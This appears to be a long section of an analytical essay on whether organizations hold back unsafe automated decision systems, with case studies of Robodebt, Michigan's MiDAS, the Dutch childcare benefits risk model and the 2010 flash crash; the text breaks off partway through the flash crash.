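In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes the paper in a personal capacity, takes the objection further. Suppose two countries each put the chance of human extinction at 50% if they build superintelligence first, 60% if their rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, racing too lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth it. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the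 other to do, and restraint can last without anyone enforcing it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

But fear of extinction restrains only those who believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a country or company that thinks the risk is negligible will race anyway. NASA's history suggests that even the people with the most to lose can get used to a danger. After *Challenger*, astronauts joined the final review before each launch and signed the authorization to fly, yet foam strikes on the shuttle still came to seem normal.

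### Where the two views part

Both views predict that some accidents will happen and that organizations will add safeguards after a public disaster. The pressure view also predicts that investigators will often find that someone had reported the problem and that the organization had come to tolerate it. Even organizations that are careful at other times should take less care when they face a deadline, a strong rival or a budget cut. New safeguards should weaken as attention fades, whereas the restraint view predicts that they will last and spread.

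The two views differ most over organizations that stand to lose heavily themselves. According to the restraint view, those organizations will be careful. According to the pressure view, they will be more careful than a welfare agency whose errors harm its clients, but will still fail sometimes because they misjudge a small risk or fear falling behind.

People can blame almost any failure on a deadline or a budget cut, so the pressure view also has to predict when caution will outweigh pressure. That should happen when the danger is unmistakable, when delay does the deployer little harm, or when regulators and courts penalize the deployer for failures. The strongest evidence against the pressure view would be a record of organizations with tight schedules and strong rivals regularly delaying their systems over warnings that were still ambiguous.

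## Whether agencies check before they automate: Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment fraud system

A welfare agency has less reason than an airline to fear its mistakes, because its clients suffer the consequences and cannot switch to another agency. But it must obey the law, and it answers to lawyers, auditors and tribunals whose job is to notice when it doesn't. Agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan were subject to these checks when they let computers decide that people owed them money.

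### How averaging produces a false debt

Australian law ties a welfare payment to what the recipient earned in each fortnight, but employers report pay to the tax office over longer periods, often a whole financial year. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by income averaging. It divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as what the person earned in each one.

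This example uses simplified benefit rates, and all amounts for Robodebt are in Australian dollars. Suppose a person earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, assigning $1,000 to each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, an income of $1,000 reduces it by $450. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each fortnight on benefit, or $5,850 in all, although the person received the correct amount. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, raising the demand to $6,435.

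Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. It would also have done no harm in this example if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the program would then have spread the income over the 13 fortnights worked and left the others at zero. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year. People mostly claim benefits because their income has stopped or fluctuates, so the method was least reliable for the people the government used it on.

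### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but a mismatch used to be only a reason to investigate. The royal commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the old procedure. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 mismatches that looked most like overpayments and checked each file. They then contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings.

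Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt unless the recipient disproved it. Some people had to show what they had earned five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people toward the website.

Officials under pressure to review more cases proposed the idea in June 2014. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand that year, and that just over 95% differed. The figure seems to count any difference, however small, so it doesn't show how much people would have overpaid. Still, this was the kind of easy test that the testing version of the claim predicts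 organizations will run, and the proposal went forward even though averaging failed it.

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the law. Its lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 one of its officials strongly advised against the plan. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the draft brief for ministers. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February 2015. The brief still included a warning that the plan would need a change in the law, but did not make the reason obvious.

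Eleven days later, a draft of the budget proposal said that no legislation was necessary. The version that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March added that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The royal commission pointed out that an honest request would have meant asking parliament to rewrite, years afterwards, the rules under which people had received their payments, and that this would certainly have met opposition.

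The government put the measure in its May 2015 budget as the main part of a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The royal commission thought the government had overestimated how much was left to collect, because the staff who reviewed the worst 20,000 or so mismatches each year had probably already found most of the money.

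On paper, the department then expanded the scheme gradually, as the restraint view would predict. It ran a pilot on 2,600 people in May and June 2015, began a manual version in July, and released the online system to a limited group a year later. But about 60% of the people in the pilot did not respond, far more than the department had assumed. Because not responding led to averaging, most people would probably get an averaged debt once the system was automatic. Officials drafted a brief about the pilot for the secretary, the department's most senior official, and later learned that it would not be sent on.

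The department launched the full system in September 2016, before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot or the manual version. It had also postponed testing the screens with users until 2017. The last part of the limited release had covered about 1,000 people. The full system sent 20,000 notices a week, contacting as many people in that time as staff had once reviewed in a year. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

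The three stages before the launch gave the department the information it needed but did not limit the scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations learn by expanding a system's authority in steps. Their argument assumes that a bad result at one step can prevent the next, but here the launch date and the savings were already in the budget.

### The warnings from 2016 to 2019

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers early in 2016 that the process lacked information needed to calculate debts properly. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations, wrote to the minister for human services explaining what was wrong with averaging. By then newspapers were reporting on many people with plainly false debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from a debt collector. They also reported a young man's suicide.

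The department replied that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, which critics took to mean an error rate of 20%. Even that was a low estimate, because averaging had produced many of the debts in the 80%, and those could be false too. Unless the debts were checked independently of the system, the 80% figure is not evidence that the system worked.

According to the Attorney-General's Department, Human Services had not obtained any legal advice of its own on averaging by 6 January 2017, four months after the full launch. The acting secretary asked for some, but the royal commission found that the permanent secretary had the work stopped. For several months that year, the department stopped applying averages to people who had not finished their reviews. It also began requiring a staff member to take a manual step before the system averaged anyone's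 income. These changes reduced the program's authority but did not fix the method, and averaging was still used in calculating between 52% and 66% of debts in later versions of the scheme.

On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that income averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Other members made similar rulings. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. It followed the tribunal's orders in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level.

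The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, might have stopped the scheme at about the same time. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with a false explanation of how Human Services had dealt with the problem. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years ministers and officials cited that report to defend the scheme against anyone who said otherwise.

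In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services, in a draft, that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm's invoice but never had the advice finalized, and did not act on it. Two court cases in 2019 finally ended the practice. A recipient named Masterton sued in February, and in March government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. The minister announced on 19 November that the government would stop relying on them, and the Federal Court declared in another recipient's case, *Amato*, that they were not sufficient evidence.

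### Repayments, compensation and the corruption findings

The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The figures differ slightly in *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission. It estimated that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who received a demand but never owed anything even on the department's figures.

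Robodebt also lost money. The Attorney-General's Department gives budgeted savings of $4.772 billion over eight financial years, actual savings of about $406 million and costs of about $971 million. That is a net loss of $565 million before the latest compensation. The government had tried to make recipients bear the cost of its errors, and the courts eventually shifted much of that cost back to the government. But this happened too late to make anyone careful in 2015, when officials saw only the promised savings.

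In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would share $475 million in compensation, separate from the refunds, under a class action settlement. The government planned to exempt the money from tax and from the income tests for benefits, and to pay it before the end of 2026.

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). On 11 March 2026, the NACC published its finding that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution because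 key admissions they made during its investigation are inadmissible in criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

The NACC cleared the other four. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the NACC had found that he did not engage in corrupt conduct and had cleared him of misleading cabinet. The royal commission had concluded that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why legislation was no longer needed.

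Most of what kept Robodebt going required no corruption. Officials left legal advice in draft, never sent the secretary the written brief on the pilot, and treated each tribunal ruling as if it concerned only one person. A defender of the restraint view could still say that the two deceptions make Robodebt unusual, since no approval process works if people lie to it, and they did occur at the two points where someone outside Human Services had the best chance of stopping the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include the legal advice, and the NACC says that the government has since made these changes. If this rule had existed in 2015, Human Services would have had to explain to cabinet why the advice no longer applied.

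### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had used a similar shortcut since 2013. That October, it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service and more accurate data among the system's goals. MiDAS cost $47 million, according to Courthouse News.

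A 2018 federal ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, describes MiDAS's "income-spreading" formula, which averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job, the formula would show $500 in each of the 13 weeks, and the person would appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

Like Robodebt, MiDAS demanded money, but it could also find people guilty of fraud, which required both an overpayment and an intention to deceive. Another ruling in the same litigation, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, describes the process. When the system flagged a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It then used logic trees, which are chains of yes-or-no rules, to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud, issued a notice and started collecting the money. A person could take over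 some of these steps, but nobody had to. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, explains that not returning the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, as did choosing certain multiple-choice answers. MiDAS could therefore infer an intention to deceive from silence, even if the claimant had never seen the questionnaire.

Teddy Broe said he missed the agency's messages. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency had sent them to an online account that he no longer opened because he was no longer on benefits. It assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest and took his tax refunds. Grant Bauserman did respond in time. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested through its website. It still took his tax refund the following June,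 then decided in September that he had been eligible all along and returned the money.

The sums grew so large because Michigan charged quadruple penalties for fraud, the highest in the country, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The state could also take the money directly from people's wages.

The error rate depends on which cases one counts. Courthouse News reported that an early state review found MiDAS had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015, an error rate of 93%. The agency's full review covered 62,784 fraud cases in which nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, or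 about 70% overall.

The agency said that in most of the reversed fraud cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. In others, they had not earned the reported wages during the weeks when they claimed benefits. Someone who owed $500 because of an honest mistake might still owe the $500 after the review, but not the penalty. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

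Investigators seem to have made the findings more accurate, although cases with and without an investigator may have differed in other ways. The agency still later reversed nearly half of the findings that investigators helped make, so requiring an investigator in every case would not have been enough. An advocate told Metro Times that many of the abusive standards remained in use after people took over from the computer.

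People rarely used the right to appeal. The review counted 4,955 fraud cases that were appealed and 62,784 that were not, so about one in 14 was appealed. Some people did not see the accusation in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that auditors wanted the agency to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the debts were calculated either.

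In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) studied 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. People who obtained at least some of the evidence behind a decision won 93% of the resolved cases, while those who obtained none won one case out of 11. Stewart warns that this is mostly a selection effect, since people with strong cases are also more likely to get the evidence. The study also includes only people who managed to bring a challenge, and most of those accused through MiDAS did not.

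The state supreme court ruled in July 2022 that the claimants could seek damages for the seizure of their property without a fair hearing. The state later settled the case.

### What officials knew, and what they avoided finding out

Much less is on record about what Michigan's officials knew before the launch than about what Australia's knew. Once MiDAS was running, they could see a clear sign of trouble in the appeals system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) cites a graph in the auditor's report showing that the number of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. In the non-fraud cases, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time. That autumn the agency said it would start having employees check the computer's findings. When the auditor's report came out the following February, the agency agreed with most of it.

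The Robodebt officials who knew most in 2015 were not the ones who gave final approval. The cabinet proposal did not mention income averaging, so a defender of the knowledge version could fairly say that cabinet did not knowingly approve an unlawful scheme. This defense is much weaker from early 2017, when ministers knew that the program averaged incomes, had read the complaints and had heard of at least one suicide. Their departments, and later the Ombudsman, also assured them that the scheme was lawful.

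The practice ended within eight weeks of the Solicitor-General's opinion arriving in September 2019, and the minister did not see the opinion for the first five. A clear enough warning did stop the scheme, but officials had avoided getting one for almost three years. They did not ask outside lawyers when their own could find only weak arguments, and they never took delivery of a critical report they had commissioned from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. Because people with the power to act can avoid receiving warnings, asking whether a warning reached them is too lenient a test of the knowledge version.

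Neither agency corrected its system quickly. Almost three years passed between the Australian Council of Social Service's letter and the end of income averaging. At the rate of late 2016, a month's delay meant more than 80,000 further notices. In Michigan, the automated findings continued for 22 months, and the agency took two more years to finish reviewing them.

### Simple methods with a great deal of authority

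Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for restraint is that organizations still use old, simple statistical methods to make decisions about people and adopt complex ones slowly. Robodebt and MiDAS fit that pattern. Robodebt relied on division, MiDAS relied on division and yes-or-no rules, and neither needed recent advances in AI. Yet both could take money from people without an official deciding the individual case, so an organization whose methods are decades old can still hand over authority in a single budget.

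Robodebt's simplicity made its flaw easy to find, but that didn't protect anyone. The Australian Council of Social Service could explain the flaw to a minister within months of the launch, which would have been much harder with a model that drew on thousands of inputs, but the department kept averaging incomes.

The simplicity of averaging may even have made people less careful. Officials defended it as something the department had always done. This was partly true, but staff had used it sparingly and with other evidence that the result was right. Its good record depended on those precautions, which Robodebt dropped. With a familiar formula, people have no obvious reason to ask for more tests, as they would with an opaque model they distrusted.

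Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for organizations whose errors harm other people, so neither Robodebt nor Michigan's system refutes their argument about companies. But slow adoption is poor evidence for that argument, because it measures how complicated a method is, not what an organization lets the method do.

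## Whether the algorithm or the policy did the harm: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system, which were simple programs with a great deal of authority, the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model and left the decisions to officials. From 2013 to 2019 the model picked out doubtful claims for childcare benefit, and officials decided each one. Tens of thousands of parents still received demands to repay large sums, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

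Many people remember the scandal as a case of an algorithm ruining families. Others think the algorithm hardly mattered, because a harsh law, suspicious officials and weak courts would have ruined the families anyway. If that is right, the Dutch case is evidence of bad government, but we can learn little from it about whether organizations hold back unsafe systems.

### How a small error could cost a year's benefit

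Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the share at 33.3% for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. About 583,000 households received the benefit when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported on it in 2020. The tax office pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so parents may have to return some money even if nobody has made a mistake.

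Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and a low-income parent receives 96% of it, or €11,520. The parent has to contribute the other €480 but pays only €300. If the benefit shrank in proportion to the costs actually paid, the parent would have to repay about €173. But the tax office took back the whole benefit when a contribution was incomplete, so the parent would have to repay €11,520. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. A high-income family with the same bill would have received about €4,000, so it would have to repay far less for the same mistake.

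According to a case summary from the University of Antwerp, the law did not let the tax office reduce a repayment demand on the grounds that it was out of proportion to the error, and the country's highest administrative court repeatedly upheld this rule. The average demand was between €27,500 and €30,000.

Other rules made the debts harder to pay. If an official had labeled a parent a fraudster and the debt was more than €3,000, the tax office assumed without checking that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. It then refused to let the parent pay in installments. The parent in the example would owe almost four times the €3,000 threshold.

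The severity of the enforcement had political causes. Around 2011 and 2012, the press revealed that people living in other EU countries, some of them Bulgarian families, were collecting Dutch benefits. The University of Antwerp puts the loss at about €10 million. The government responded with stricter enforcement, and the tax office had to show that its new anti-fraud methods paid for themselves. As Amnesty International points out, this requirement rewarded the office for recovering money whether or not the accusations were true.

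### What the model did and what officials did

The tax office introduced its "risk classification model" in April 2013 and ran it every month before paying childcare and rent benefits. The developers had compared past examples of correct and incorrect applications to find which features were associated with errors. The model gave each application points for several dozen features and added them up. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher its score. The points for each feature changed as new examples came in, so the same application could score differently a few months later.

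*Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, an official list of the risk model's features, includes the distance from home to nursery, how many times the applicant had moved, and how many debts the applicant still owed. Including debts could have created a loop in which one demand for repayment made another investigation more likely.

Another feature was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since a model that gives foreigners extra risk points treats people differently by nationality, even if it doesn't distinguish between foreign nationalities. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), identifies the "age" of a person's citizen service number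 as a second way nationality entered the model. Presumably people who immigrated as adults tend to have newer numbers.

The ministry confirmed that the model had also counted low income as a risk from at least March 2016, while a higher income lowered the score, as the magazine LINDA. reported. *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis, compares other applicants with those whom the model selected and officials then checked. Only 23% of the selected group had a partner, against 86% of the others, and their average welfare payment was €1,172, against €123. The model sent officials mainly to the people who could least afford to repay a year's benefit. These differences don't prove that the model was inaccurate, because single parents on welfare may have made more errors in a complicated system.

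The tax office automatically approved applications with low scores and held back payment on those with the highest scores until an official had examined the file. The model therefore had the authority to approve or delay a claim, but not to refuse one, demand money or accuse anyone of fraud. The University of Antwerp describes flagged parents as losing their benefit without any human assessment. That conflicts with the accounts of the government and Amnesty International, though a family whose money had stopped before anyone opened its file could easily have got that impression.

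The official who opened the file did not know why the model had chosen it. Officials could check whether the documents were in order but not whether the suspicion was reasonable. They could also label a parent a fraudster however small the error.

The scores were also used outside this procedure. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) examined their wider use, which included several pilot projects. The tax office also added them to the work of a separate screening team. A score that developers had designed to decide which files to read first could therefore be used in other assessments of the same person.

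### What the investigations found

Some of the warnings came from outside the tax office. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies, including the national audit court and the National Ombudsman, warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the Ombudsman published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The scandal became widely known in 2018, but the tax office kept using the model until November 2019 and withdrew it in July 2020.

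The data protection authority reported that same month. Members of parliament's finance committee (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2020) summarized its findings as three breaches of privacy law. Only one concerned the model's use of citizenship. The others were that the tax office had kept records of Dutch people's second nationalities, and that officials had used nationality when searching for organized fraud. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million. According to Computable, a Dutch technology publication, the office should have erased the second nationalities in January 2014 because they had no bearing on anyone's right to the benefit.

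In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, its report on how the government had fought benefit fraud. The committee concluded that for years parents had no real chance to prove their innocence. When parents asked which document was missing or wrong, the tax office often would not tell them. The cabinet resigned the following month and admitted that people with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated.

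In an October 2021 report, Amnesty International called the model's use of citizenship racial profiling and found that the tax office had not assessed the model's risk to human rights before using it. Although the report is mostly about the algorithm, Amnesty did not blame it for the whole scandal. It described the model as a small but important part of a larger collection of harsh rules, rigid interpretations and ignored complaints.

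### How many victims there were

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognized 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognized parent is entitled to at least €30,000. Before any payments for additional damage, awards averaged about €40,400 and totaled nearly €1.8 billion.

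In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of these parents had not been victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the compensation scheme and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). In the disputed cases, the tax office had stopped a benefit, apparently without first writing to the parent. Government auditors have since confirmed that records of such letters exist and are accurate. NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials knew of the records but feared appearing to mistreat parents again. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that ignoring the warnings also delayed help for victims.

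In another letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the government called this account incorrect and incomplete. It argued that the records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the matter would require assessing every parent again, which the government refuses to do. It will not ask anyone to return the money.

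In June 2026 a court ruled in the case of one such family, whose members had received €718,250 between them. It accepted the letters as evidence and found that the tax office had not acted unlawfully. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Eerenberg (Financiën)*, the state secretary's answers to parliament, Eerenberg (2026) stresses that the court did not decide whether the mother should have counted as a victim, and that the family could still appeal. By the end of that month, the state had used the records in eight civil cases and found letters in all eight, but these cases are not a fair sample of compensated parents.

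If NRC is right, the number of recognized parents the tax office treated unfairly is closer to 24,000 than 44,000, at least by the compensation scheme's own standards. This would not affect the data protection authority's finding that the model discriminated, which was not based on how many people later received compensation. Even where the records contain a letter, the penalty for not answering it may have been unreasonable.

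In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable to the children of a mother from whom the tax office had reclaimed large sums over eight years. The state had already accepted liability to the mother. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports the court's reasoning that the state could have foreseen the family's severe financial distress and should have considered the children's interests. The court called the case exceptional, said the ruling does not establish liability to all children of affected parents, and has not yet set the damages.

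We can't tell from either development how much harm the model did, because NRC's report is about letters and the court's reasoning is about the demands for repayment. The reclaims in the Hague case covered 2007 and 2011 to 2017, so some of the family's troubles probably began before the model existed.

### The case against blaming the computer

Paul Henman, an Australian scholar of social policy and technology, argues that Robodebt was not a techno-failure. This is plausible because officials chose the unlawful method, and better software would only have applied it more efficiently.

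The Dutch case may support the argument even better, because officials there did much the same things without the model. A special team investigated childcare agencies and their customers as groups, and staff handled the files by hand. According to the tax information service Nextens, an agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax office kept parents' second nationalities in an Excel spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign origin. After receiving an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

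The law also explains the size of the debts better than the model does. In the example of the parent who underpaid by €180, the model could only have led the tax office to look at the file. The other €11,000 or so of the debt came from the rule. The tax office used the same model for rent benefit, yet the national scandal was about childcare benefit, where the sums were large and a minor error could ruin a family financially. The comparison is imperfect, since the two benefits differed in other ways and the government has a separate compensation scheme for some recipients of other benefits, but it fits the view that the rule caused most of the harm.

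Even the right to appeal gave parents little protection. Australia's appeals tribunal at least ruled against income averaging, but the Dutch judges agreed with the tax office. A parent who reached the highest administrative court could lose even after proving that the only error was a missing signature.

People who hold this view can also explain why the model discriminated. It learned from files that officials had already judged. If officials had checked foreigners more closely, they would have found more errors among them, and the model would have treated foreign nationality as a sign of error. Researchers at the University of Antwerp think this happened, which would mean that the model reproduced the officials' prejudice.

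### What automation added

The usual reply is that automation makes a bad policy worse by applying it to more people, hiding the reasons for decisions and removing staff who might have objected. The Dutch evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

The model did not multiply investigations the way Robodebt multiplied debt notices, because an official still had to examine every file it selected, and the number of officials limited the number of files. Bulk requests for documents, a much more ordinary kind of automation, seem to have contributed more to the scale of the harm. Computers produced at least some of the tax office's letters, and a parent who did not reply could lose the benefit without anyone assessing the individual case. Failing to reply also counted against people in Michigan. According to Eerenberg, about 34,000 parents have received recognition because of institutional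 bias in at least one year, but finding out how many of them were affected through these mass mailings would require going through the files by hand. They may well outnumber the parents who got into trouble because of the model.

The model did obscure the reasons for decisions, but tax office staff also refused to explain decisions to parents in the investigations run by hand. When an official picks out Ghanaians, at least one person in the office knows it and can object or tell a journalist. The spreadsheet in Eindhoven came to light because somebody could open it and read it. When the model gave a parent extra points for being foreign, the official who received the file did not know. Journalists, members of parliament and regulators could not find out either, because for years they had no meaningful information about how the model worked.

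There is less evidence that the model removed people who would have objected. The University of Antwerp notes that European tax offices adopted machine learning at about the time they were cutting staff after the 2008 financial crisis, which left fewer people to deal with complaints. This is a reasonable worry, but Dutch officials did review the selected files, and many of them applied the harsh rule anyway. The model may also have affected their judgment. The computer approved low-scoring claims, so these officials saw mainly files it had marked as risky. With few ordinary files for comparison, they could easily have come to believe that fraud was widespread.

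### Which harms came from the model

The harm that most clearly came from the model was unequal suspicion. Its scores made foreigners and people with low incomes more likely to have their payments held up and their papers searched for errors. This harmed even parents who turned out to have done nothing wrong, because a family that depends on a monthly childcare payment may not be able to wait for it.

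For some parents, the model also set off everything that followed, because no official would otherwise have opened their file. Nobody knows how many such parents there were. When the compensation office looked for bias against an individual parent, it asked whether the tax office had stopped the benefit without an individual assessment, demanded too many documents, conducted a zero-tolerance investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over a trivial irregularity. These questions all concern how officials treated a case after it came to their attention. The figure of 43,753 recognized victims therefore doesn't measure how many people an algorithm harmed, although commentators sometimes use it that way.

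The model did not cause the all-or-nothing rule, the automatic assumption of bad intent, the refusal of installments, the group investigations or the court decisions that let all this continue. It also cannot have caused anything that happened before April 2013.

If the tax office had instead chosen the same number of files at random, officials would have investigated about as many families, but fewer of them would have been poor or foreign. If the model predicted errors better than chance, officials would probably also have found fewer errors and so reclaimed less money. Because the law punished trivial mistakes so heavily, a more accurate model would have done more harm by finding more of them.

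This makes it difficult to say that the algorithm played no part in the harm, and it is a problem for the testing version of the restraint view. An ordinary test would have measured how often the selected applications contained errors, and the model might have passed. The danger was in what the tax office did to a family after finding an error. Someone would have had to test the model, the officials and the law together to discover that danger, and no one at the tax office had much reason to do so while the recovered money was supposed to pay for the search.

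## Whether firms that bear their own losses take care: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Robodebt, Michigan's fraud system and the Dutch risk model mainly harmed people outside the agencies that ran them. A trading firm whose program goes wrong loses its own money, often within minutes. If self-interest is enough to make organizations careful, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect for most companies that use AI, trading firms should be careful.

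### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of this in the next 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together and published their report that September. It is on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

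The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Investors use the contract to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. According to the joint report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time to protect shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

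A rule like this normally stops a large seller from swamping the market, because the program sells slowly when trading is light and faster when it is heavy. This works only if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. High-speed traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They don't hold large positions for long, so they soon began selling the contracts to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-speed traders and slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell.

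This could speed up the selling. Suppose, for simplicity, that other investors trade 10,000 contracts every minute, so the program sells 900. If the buyers keep these, total volume is 10,900, and the program sells 981 in the next minute. Its sales soon level off at about 989 a minute.

Now suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands ten times. The first 900 contracts add 9,000 to the volume, making 19,000, so the program sells 1,710 in the next minute and 2,439 in the minute after that. Its sales approach 9,000 a minute, although nobody has become more willing to own the contracts. If each contract changes hands *k* times, selling one contract leads the program to sell another 0.09 × *k* a minute later. When *k* is above about 11, sales keep accelerating until the program has nothing left to sell.

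By 2:45:28 there were orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, had an automatic stop that triggered when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the E-mini's price more than six index points at once. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then set a new price by auction. CME Group, the exchange's owner, says the market reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

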